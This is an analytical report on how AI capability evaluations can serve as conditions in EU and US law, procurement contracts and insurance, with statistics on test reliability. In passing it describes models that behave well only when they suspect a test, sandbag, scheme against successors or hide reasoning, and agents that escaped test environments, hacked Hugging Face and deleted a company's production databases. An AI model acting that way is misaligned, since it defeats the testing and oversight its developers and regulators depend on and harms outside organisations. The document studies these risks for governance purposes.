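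One response is to make tests more realistic or to study real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors should sample a model when it does not think they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. More realistic tests may not be enough either. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) describes a model with hidden aims that behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it is sure that the situation is real, so removing the signs of a test would not expose it.

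### Chance error

Even with perfect elicitation and an honest model, 100 exercises are a small sample. A Wilson interval turns a count of successes into a range of plausible true success rates. For n exercises, of which the model solves a share p, the ends of the range are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With z = 1.96, this is a 95% interval, meaning about 95% of ranges calculated this way will contain the true rate. For 15 flags out of 100, the formula gives (0.169 ± 0.073) / 1.038, or about 9% to 23%. The model has passed the test, but its true rate could still be above the 20% limit. With 60 flags out of 400, the score is the same, but the whole range is below the limit.

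| Flags captured | Score | 95% Wilson interval | All below 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 25 | 16% | 6.4% to 34.7% | No |
| 12 of 100 | 12% | 7.0% to 19.8% | Yes |
| 14 of 100 | 14% | 8.5% to 22.1% | No |
| 15 of 100 | 15% | 9.3% to 23.3% | No |
| 60 of 400 | 15% | 11.8% to 18.8% | Yes |

The developer's 14 flags are therefore not enough to show that the true rate is below 20%. The first row shows what an evaluator might get after using 75 of the 100 exercises to tune the prompt. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many exercises, which is a lot more work but possible.

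The extra exercises have to be new, because the calculation treats the set as a random sample from a larger supply of similar tasks. Suppose the model always captures the same 15 flags. Four runs through the same 100 exercises will then give 60 out of 400, but the evaluator will have learned nothing more about how the model would do on other tasks, so the narrower range would be misleading. Near-copies of one exercise cause the same problem.

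A developer can make a model look less capable by running a test several times and reporting only the lowest score. Suppose a model passes if it captures 20 flags or fewer in 100 exercises. A model with a 25% chance of capturing each flag has about a 15% chance of passing in a single run. If the developer makes ten independent runs and reports the lowest score, the chance of passing rises to about 80%.

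A test result's confidence interval accounts only for chance variation. If the prompt was poor, a larger test will just give a more precise estimate of how the model performs with that prompt.

### The tested model and the released one

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and recommended against deploying it. With Anthropic's permission, Apollo later compared that version with the released one. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that the released model schemed half as often when the prompt gave it no goal and no nudge, but that there was no significant change when the prompt strongly nudged it towards a goal. In this case, the early test made the model look worse than the released version was, but further training could also make a model more dangerous.

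Evaluators could test the final version, but they would have less time before release. Even then, the model's use can change while the model itself stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute suggests testing again after a significant change, such as a link to web search or other software, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. Outside developments, such as the release of better agent software, can also matter.

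### Dangers that arise before release

Testing the final version of a model, or applying rules only at release, comes too late to prevent harm that happens earlier. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged early signals that could have triggered a faster response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Its agents had used Artifactory, a tool for storing software, as an improvised message board, and later used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems in tests before release.

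Developers also use models internally, often long before releasing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to corrupt its successor. The risk from such a model depends partly on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, and no test of the model can measure those controls.

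Training can also remove evidence of scheming. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model escapes detection in its final version only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and researchers cannot follow its reasoning. An earlier version might have been clumsier or easier to read. If developers repeatedly see alarming reasoning during training and respond by training on nicer-looking examples, the reasoning may look better while the model's aims stay the same. Apollo is "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, but thinks it likely enough to justify outside checks of earlier versions and of the training data.

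Stopping a danger before it appears requires forecasting it. Developers look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to pause when they find these precursors. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can predict how long the gap between precursor and dangerous abilities will be, or whether there will be one.

### Making a low score more reliable

A safety margin allows for some of these errors. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to include one when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under the example rule, a regulator could require the whole 95% interval to lie below 20%, which would limit the developer to 12 flags out of 100. If the regulator also expected better tools to add five percentage points after release, the interval would have to lie below 15%, and the limit would drop to 8 flags. The part of the margin that covers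 chance can be calculated with a formula, but the allowance for weak elicitation or sandbagging is a judgement, which the regulator should state openly.

Reporting the elicitation effort makes that judgement easier. The evaluator could list the hours of work, the number of attempts, the safeguards turned off and any fine-tuning, and show how the score changed as the effort grew. If the score was still rising when the evaluator stopped, 14% is a minimum. If the scores from several methods, tried over several weeks, all levelled off near 14%, the model's true limit is more likely to be close to that figure, although a sandbagging model could produce the same pattern.

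Repeated tests help evaluators track changes over time and reduce the effect of chance, provided that each round uses new tasks. Four rounds of 100 tasks on an unchanged model, under the same settings, would give a confidence interval as narrow as that of a single 400-task test. If the developer has retrained the model between rounds, the evaluator cannot pool the results and must rely on the newest 100 tasks alone.

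## Evaluations as conditions in law

Even with a safety margin and a full account of the elicitation, a regulator could not enforce the example rule as it stands, because it leaves out most of what a law has to settle. A legal check that rests on an evaluation has six parts:

1. Who has the duty? A law can oblige the developer to have its model tested, or empower a regulator to test it.
2. What triggers the duty? In the example rule it is a release. It could also be the model's size, a date in the calendar or an accident.
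3. Who may evaluate? The law can accept the developer's own staff, any outsider, or only outsiders who meet some standard.
4. What evidence is due? A score is the least a law could ask for, and access to the model itself is close to the most.
5. Who receives the evidence? It may go to a regulator, the company's board or the public.
6. What follows from a bad result? The answer may be a ban, a fine or only embarrassment.

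The example rule specifies the trigger and the consequence but leaves the other four open. Real laws tend to do the reverse. The European and American instruments described here specify much about who must assess what, but none sets a numerical limit that a model must stay under.

### The developer's duty in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, this means a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and that could spread widely and seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

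Article 55, which activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces, requires these developers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". They must attack their own models to find weaknesses, document the results, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A developer can meet this duty with its own staff, since the article doesn't require an outside evaluator. The phrase "state of the art" allows the required tests to change over time, but the developer and the regulator may disagree about what it means at a given time.

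Developers that sign the Code of Practice can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, while others must show compliance another way. Appendix 3.5 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

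Both of the appendix's exceptions leave room for judgement. One exempts a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. This avoids repeating weeks of work for a minor update, but the developer makes the comparison itself, and a small change in a model's tools can greatly increase what it can do. The other applies when a reasonable search finds no qualified evaluator, which could happen often in a field this small. A developer that starts looking two weeks before launch should not be able to rely on this exception, but the regulator would have to examine the search to determine whether it was reasonable.

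### The Commission's own power to test

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties and test models itself. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying, if the documents it has requested are insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases it must first consult a board of member-state representatives, and its request for access must give reasons and set a deadline.

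*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access that the European Commission can require when it evaluates a model. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, including access beyond what the developer's employees have. It can set minimum connection speeds, which matters because some evaluators have had to share one capped connection with other testers. The developer must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the work. The Commission may make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which would keep the developer from learning what the test contains.

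The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Article 92 requires them to meet the Act's criteria for its scientific panel, which cover expertise in AI, independence from developers and the ability to work diligently and objectively. The regulation also requires the Commission to assess their information security and to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer concerned or another developer over at least the previous 12 months. These are factors to weigh, so an expert who worked for a developer six months ago is not automatically excluded. A strict ban might leave few candidates, since nearly all the best-known evaluators have worked with developers. The developer can object to an expert, with reasons, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt.

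The Commission normally selects experts through an open call with published criteria, and it may keep a standing list of them. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use ordinary public procurement.

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists refusing access among the grounds for fining a developer, alongside breaches of the Act and misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

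Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a breach appears likely at first sight. This is the closest any of these instruments comes to the ban in the example rule, but officials have to judge the whole case, whereas a score of 21% would be enough to trigger that ban.

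The office has strong powers but few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people. A unit of that size could hardly fully assess every frontier model, so it will probably have to choose a few cases and rely on outside experts.

### Whether EU law covers tests before release

The first cases concern models that hacked outside organisations while their developers were testing them, including an OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen,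 the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as replying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

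Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents. It covers models on the EU market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that two of the Act's articles exempt models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach that market. The incidents happened during testing, so they seem to fall under the exemption, but Bloomberg's sources said they could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

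The Act's text offers support to both sides. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. But the duty applies only to general-purpose models, and the Act's definition excludes models still in research. The Commission might answer that both companies already sell general-purpose models in Europe and that the incidents reveal how they manage risk in general. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the companies meant to run simulated tests, so the Commission would have to argue that reaching real servers by accident counts as real-world testing.

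The outcome affects more than these two companies. When the powers took effect, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission could evaluate models before release. If the exemption is as broad as developers could argue, the Commission would lack that power during the months when a capable model is used only by its developer. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that, for this reason, legal experts were questioning how far the Commission's powers extend. An outside evaluator might still get access before release, but only if the developer had signed the Code or agreed to the evaluation.

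### Three American states

In the United States, the laws on frontier models come from the states, and only Illinois requires an outside check. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third such state law, after those of California and New York, and the first to make developers hire an independent auditor every year.

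According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement doesn't start until 1 January 2028. It applies to frontier developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a $3 million penalty is 0.015% of revenue, one two-hundredth of the EU's 3%.

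The audit is of the company and need not include any test of a model. The clause, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires an outsider to conduct a yearly "independent audit" of whether the developer complies with that section of the law. The same section requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including its approach to using third parties to assess them. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the auditors as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards". Catastrophic risks here include a model contributing to mass casualties or major property damage by helping with weapons, attacking autonomously or escaping its developer's control.

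If a developer writes the example rule into its framework, an auditor in Illinois could check whether the company ran the 100 exercises on the model it released, whether the score was at most 20%, and whether managers held back the release if the score was higher. If the framework sets the limit at 60% instead, a model that solves 55 exercises complies, and the auditor has no grounds to object.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a similar framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their risk assessments and how far third-party evaluators took part. A developer that used none can say so and still comply. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the law defines these narrowly, in terms of death,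 injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the definition.

New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with an audit requirement, but the NYU centre reports that the clause was removed after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. The amended act, S.8828, takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. The law's main additions are the audit requirement, stronger internal channels for whistleblowers and a ban on separate AI rules by local governments.

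Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three states' laws together as essentially a national framework. The second description seems more accurate for most duties, because a developer can write one framework for all three states. The exception is the Illinois audit requirement, though its effect may reach beyond that state. A company that has to prove to an Illinois auditor that it follows its framework will find it hard to ignore the same framework elsewhere.

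### Federal proposals and the power to override the states

Congress has not enacted an equivalent. Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier companies. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill in the House of Representatives and has not become law.

Congress could also override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. If Congress overrode the state laws before 2028 without requiring audits itself, the only American audit mandate for frontier developers would end before anyone had carried out an audit under it.

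### The White House Accord

The signatories of the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence are Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. As Mascellino reports, its single page of text says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways
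- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

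On paper, the Accord calls for an outside check on whether a company's controls work, which the laws of California and New York do not require. It covers training as well as deployment, so it avoids the dispute over the EU's research exemption. But a company that ignores the Accord breaks no law, and the auditor's findings go to the company's own board. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, even though Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a stricter rule.

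### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who has the duty | Trigger | Who may evaluate | Evidence and recipient | After a breach or bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer | Model has systemic risk | Developer's staff or outsiders | Documented tests; incident reports to the AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Developers that signed | Assessment of a systemic risk | Qualified independent outsiders, with two exceptions | Model report to the AI Office | Developer may lose the Code as proof of compliance |
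| AI Act, Article 92 | AI Office may test; developer must give access | Insufficient information, or a possible systemic risk | AI Office or experts it appoints | Access to the model, for the Commission | Fine or restrictions on the model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Every year from 2028 | Independent third party | Public framework; audit of compliance | Penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
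| California SB 53 | Large developers | New model, yearly review or serious incident | Developer decides | Public framework and release reports; incident reports to the state | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Similar to California, from 2027 | Developer decides | Public framework; incident reports to the state | Penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
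| White House Accord | Six signatory companies | Training and deployment | Independent external auditor or evaluator | Reports to a committee of the board | No legal penalty |

Only the EU Code and Illinois's SB 315 give developers a regular duty to bring in an outsider. The Code binds only its signatories and has exceptions, and the Illinois duty has not begun. Article 92 allows the Commission to bring in an outsider when it chooses. California and New York require disclosure, and Article 55 requires testing but allows anyone competent to do it.

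Standards of competence are rarer still. The Code calls for "adequately qualified" evaluators, and Article 92 relies on the criteria for the scientific panel. The central audit clause in Illinois requires independence but specifies no qualifications, and the Accord's description of its auditor is similar. None of them requires a licence or accreditation for AI evaluators, so for now the developer or the Commission decides who is qualified.

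### The case for mandates

Developers' own promises let them decide when to use external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote safety policies in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they will use them "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". A company in a hurry can decide that an external evaluation is not appropriate or feasible. A legal duty removes most of that discretion, although the Code restores some of it by making an exception for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one.

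A mandate also protects the more careful company. If one developer waits six weeks for an outside assessment and its rival does not, the rival gains the advantage of releasing first. A law that makes both wait removes that advantage, but only between developers it covers. This is one reason a shared approach among states, or a federal one, would be more valuable than a strict statute in a single state.

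The legal power to compel access matters most after something has gone wrong, when a company has the most to hide. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, the investigators could not query the main model involved. By contrast, a developer that denied the Commission's experts access to a model in an Article 92 evaluation would risk a fine. The AI Office also needed formal requests to get more from OpenAI and Anthropic than the companies had volunteered.

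### The case against

Cost is the most obvious objection. Charnock and colleagues favour deep outside assessments but accept that these take time and money on both sides and may slow or displace other work. The assessments also put trade secrets at greater risk. The revenue threshold in Illinois partly answers the objection, since a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue can afford an audit, but it doesn't address the shortage of skilled people. If several large developers all need auditors in 2028, the work may go to firms that have experience auditing companies but don't know how to test models.

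The methods are also immature. Goyal and colleagues list the lack of clear standards for an effective audit among the field's known problems. Their experiments suggest that no single set of resources suits every audit. In simulated audits, more data and computing power helped most in measuring whether a classifier treated two groups differently, while access to the model's internals mattered more for detecting manipulated answers. A statute that fixed one list of resources would give some auditors more than they need and others too little. The EU regulation sensibly ties access to the aims of each evaluation.

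The immaturity of evaluation methods is a good reason not to write a threshold like 20% into a statute, since a model could pass for any of the reasons that make a low score unreliable. It is a weaker reason to reject every mandate, because checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, on the model it released, and followed the results is closer to ordinary auditing and needs much less new science. Illinois has chosen this kind of check and left over a year to prepare for it.

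Checking a company against its own framework is also the task most open to box-ticking. It rewards companies that promise little, and a developer worried about failing can make its framework vaguer. Publishing the framework limits this, because journalists, customers and rival companies can see what is missing. The law could provide a stronger remedy by setting minimum contents, such as which risks the developer must test for, what records it must keep and how it will decide whether to release a model. The auditor could then fail a company for having a weak framework as well as for breaking its promises.

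## Evaluations as conditions in contracts and insurance

No law yet sets a numerical limit that a model must stay under, but two companies can write one into a contract. Suppose a cloud company wants to offer a developer's new model to its customers, but does not want to sell them a capable hacking tool. With an acceptance test, the cloud company pays nothing until the model has scored 20% or less on a named set of cyber tasks. With a warranty, it can pay at once, because the developer promises that the score is true and owes compensation if it is not. Both cover the model as it is on the day of the sale, so the cloud company also needs the right to test again after an update and to end the contract if the new score is too high.

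### A clause built on the example rule

In plain words, the clause could read:

1. *Model.* This agreement covers one version of the model, identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights. A model with a different fingerprint is a new version.
2. *Test.* The model attempts 100 exercises that neither party has seen, in a named release of Inspect. It gets five separate runs at each exercise, with a command line, at least a million tokens per run and no active safeguards. It solves an exercise if any run captures the flag.
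3. *Evaluator.* An evaluator that both parties have approved runs the test and sends them the full run record. They split its fee, whatever the result. A named substitute takes over if the first evaluator is unavailable.
4. *Acceptance.* The buyer pays once the evaluator reports that the model solved no more than 20 exercises.
5. *Warranty.* The developer promises that it is supplying the version that passed, and that it knows of no comparable test in which that version solved more than 20%.
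6. *Retest.* The evaluator repeats the test once a year, and before the developer changes the weights or gives the model new tools. It gets 30 days with each new version while the old one stays in service.
7. *Failure.* The buyer may refuse a new version that fails. If the version in use fails, the buyer may suspend it at once. It may end the contract and recover any prepaid fees if the developer has not supplied a passing version within 30 days.
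8. *Disputes.* Either party may ask for one repeat, by a second named evaluator on 100 new exercises. The parties add the two results together, and the model passes if it solved no more than 40 of the 200.

The retest trigger lists specific changes because, if the term were "major update", the developer could call every update minor. The yearly test is required even if the model has not changed, because evaluators may have found better ways to draw out its abilities.

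The dispute procedure matters because repeating a test can give a different result. If a developer that fails could demand a repeat and keep the better result, a model with a 25% chance of solving each exercise would pass about 28% of the time instead of 15%. Adding the two results together would keep this to about 17%. Honest developers could also fail by chance, since a model with an 18% chance of solving each exercise would fail about one test in four. A safety margin would protect the buyer better, but more good models would fail.

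The test runs without safeguards, but the cloud company's customers will use a version that has them, so the company may want a second test of the service as sold. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private buyers to test the system their business will use, because a demonstration on a separate connection to the model would not show how that system behaves.

### What the US government asks of its suppliers

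The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, has put similar rights into a standard contract clause for language models. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and suspend use of the model at any time. A supplier has seven days to report a material change that weakens the safeguards or makes the answers worse. Zava points out that the seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, so the government may learn of it only after it has taken effect.

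Before replacing a model, the supplier must make "reasonable efforts" to give the government access to the successor alongside the old one for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 days if it is minor. Zava does not read this as a guarantee. A supplier that only resells another company's model must pass on a retirement notice within five business days and make its best efforts to arrange access to the successor.

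*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause overrides a supplier's conflicting terms of service. This could matter because a supplier's ordinary terms might restrict how customers may test its model.

Suppliers and GSA disagreed about how much a supplier should pay for failing a test and how much it should be told about the test. The March 2026 draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), did not require the government to disclose its test data or methods. It also made a supplier liable for the cost of removing a system if the government ended the contract because the system broke the draft's rules on "unbiased AI". Under the revised draft GSA published in June, the government could still test without warning, but would have to reveal its benchmarks if it penalised a supplier for bias (Pullin,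 Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The supplier would also get written notice and a chance to fix the problem before it owed anything (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The final clause caps a supplier's liability for removal costs at 25% of the affected order, according to Will.

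The June arrangement for benchmarks seems a fair compromise because suppliers can contest a result that costs them money but cannot train a model to pass a test they have not seen.

GSA's clause differs from the sample clause in two ways. The government is the buyer and does its own testing, so no third party is needed. The clause also sets no pass mark, and an official can suspend a model without citing a score. Brundage and colleagues want governments to go further and require outside audits of frontier developers in public purchasing, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence.

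### The panel that was to verify AGI

In a much larger private agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Willison, a software developer, quotes the terms in his blog's history of the clause. Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that the companies would also share revenue until AGI was verified.

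OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to deny it. Neither could be trusted to judge alone, which is a good reason to appoint a panel. But the panel would have had to decide whether a disputed concept applied, with a great deal of money at stake and no measure as simple as a count of captured flags.

Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged, but two months later they dropped the clause. The Decoder reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and that OpenAI will pay Microsoft royalties through 2030. Both companies said the new terms were more predictable. A fixed date is easier to apply than a judgement about whether AGI has been achieved, but these payments no longer depend on what the technology can do.

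### Insurance that depends on testing

An insurer can give companies a reason to have their AI systems evaluated by refusing to cover untested systems or by charging more to cover them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up launched in 2025, has built its business on this idea. Kvist, one of its founders, told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk, and that insurers can often require companies to take particular steps to get certified.

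AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents that companies build on top of models. It does not assess whether the underlying frontier model is dangerous. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* by Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, the standard has more than 50 requirements in six areas, including safety, security and reliability. An outside auditor collects evidence and writes the report each year, while AIUC tests the agent and repeats the technical tests every quarter. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, describes the process as a review of the agent's code, configuration and logs, followed by thousands of hostile prompts. BSI offers the audit of a company's policies and controls through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

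ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get an insurance policy backed by the AIUC-1 standard, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The policy covers what the company's agents do when customers use them. The certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

The main weakness is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were inflated. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. That is a better incentive than rating agencies had, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC keeps rather than passes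 to other insurers.

The company seeking a certificate also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify, and AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". A buyer who sees only the certificate may be relying on a test of a different product. Zeltser advises buyers to check which model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

### Whether insurers can price the risk

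Insurers set a price by estimating how often a loss will happen and how large it will be. They have millions of past claims for car accidents but very few for serious harm by AI agents. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, write that the break-ins by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models caused no reported damage, so those incidents were a warning to insurers but provided no losses to use in their estimates.

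An insurer that covers 100 companies for a year and receives no claims can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of a claim is below about 3% per company per year. If a claim would cost $10 million, the fair price for one company could be anything from almost nothing to $300,000. To show that the chance is below 0.1%, the insurer would need about 3,000 company-years without a claim, and by then the companies would have replaced their models many times. Losses may also arrive together, because a flaw in one popular model could affect hundreds of insured companies on the same day, whereas car accidents are mostly independent.

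Insurers are unsure what their existing policies cover. Traditional cyber policies usually assume a specific security event, such as an intruder stealing data, and Rooprai and Saini found MSIG, QBE and Beazley reviewing whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS Software. In *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, Salangsang (2026) uses this case to ask which policy should pay. Lewin-Smith, the chief executive of the start-up Testudo, told S&P Global that traditional insurers were paying claims on a risk "that they don't really understand". Testudo sells cover for generative AI and so benefits from this claim, but the insurers' own reviews support it.

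Some insurers sell specific AI cover anyway. Munich Re, AXA XL and Armilla AI offer policies against problems such as a model that performs worse than promised or gives false answers. These losses should be easier to price, because they are probably more frequent and a customer can measure a model's error rate before buying cover. *Armilla AI*, from Lloyd's, describes Armilla as the first firm authorised to write policies for the Lloyd's insurance market that deals only in AI liability.

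Outside tests could help insurers with rarer losses, but an insurer would first have to learn whether agents that pass a test cause fewer losses than agents that fail, because a test score is not the probability of a claim. AIUC says it will track what goes wrong, and after some years its records could show whether its certificate predicts losses.

A policy's limit also weakens the incentive to guard against catastrophes. An insurer that pays at most $50 million has no financial reason to care whether an attack costs $50 million or $50 billion. Insurance can therefore reward testing for ordinary failures, but it seems a poor substitute for government rules on the dangers that most concern frontier evaluators.

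Governments can influence how much of this cover exists. Insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or refuse these requests quickly, and to buy only from frontier developers with explicit AI cover. Two of the paper's many authors work at AIUC, which could benefit if such cover spreads.

### Contract compared with law

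Contracts can change faster than statutes. GSA took about seven months to get from a first draft to a clause in force, while Illinois's audit duty will start almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. GSA moved this quickly by issuing its clause as a "class deviation" from its own regulations, and formal rulemaking still has to follow. Two companies could agree on the sample clause in weeks and update the exercises at each renewal.

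But a contract binds only the parties. If the model fails its test, the cloud company can refuse it, but the developer can still sell it to someone else. Both parties may prefer a low score, since the developer wants to be paid and the cloud company wants something to sell. They could agree on lenient exercises or a lenient evaluator, and nobody else, including the people hackers might attack, would have the right to object.

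A buyer's interests can also conflict with safety, and a buyer with enough power can use a contract to weaken safeguards as well as to test them. GSA's March draft would have barred an AI system from refusing government requests on the basis of the supplier's own policies. Pullin and colleagues had identified this provision as a major concern for suppliers whose products have built-in safeguards, and GSA dropped it in June.

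Small buyers usually have to accept the developer's standard terms. Zava recommends copying the structure of GSA's clause, but warns private companies not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power. A firm that spends a few thousand dollars a year on a model has little chance of getting a version without safeguards, and could hardly afford several weeks of an evaluator's time.

A small buyer can keep its own set of test cases and run them before each change of model. On 30 September 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which gave customers 61 days to test the recommended replacement, Sonnet 5.5. Such tests show whether the new model does the customer's work, but not whether it is dangerous. To judge the danger, a small buyer depends on what others have found, and it may not be able to tell how much freedom they had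 to investigate. Brundage and colleagues note that the contracts giving outside assessors access to non-public information are rarely public.

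## What evaluators need access to

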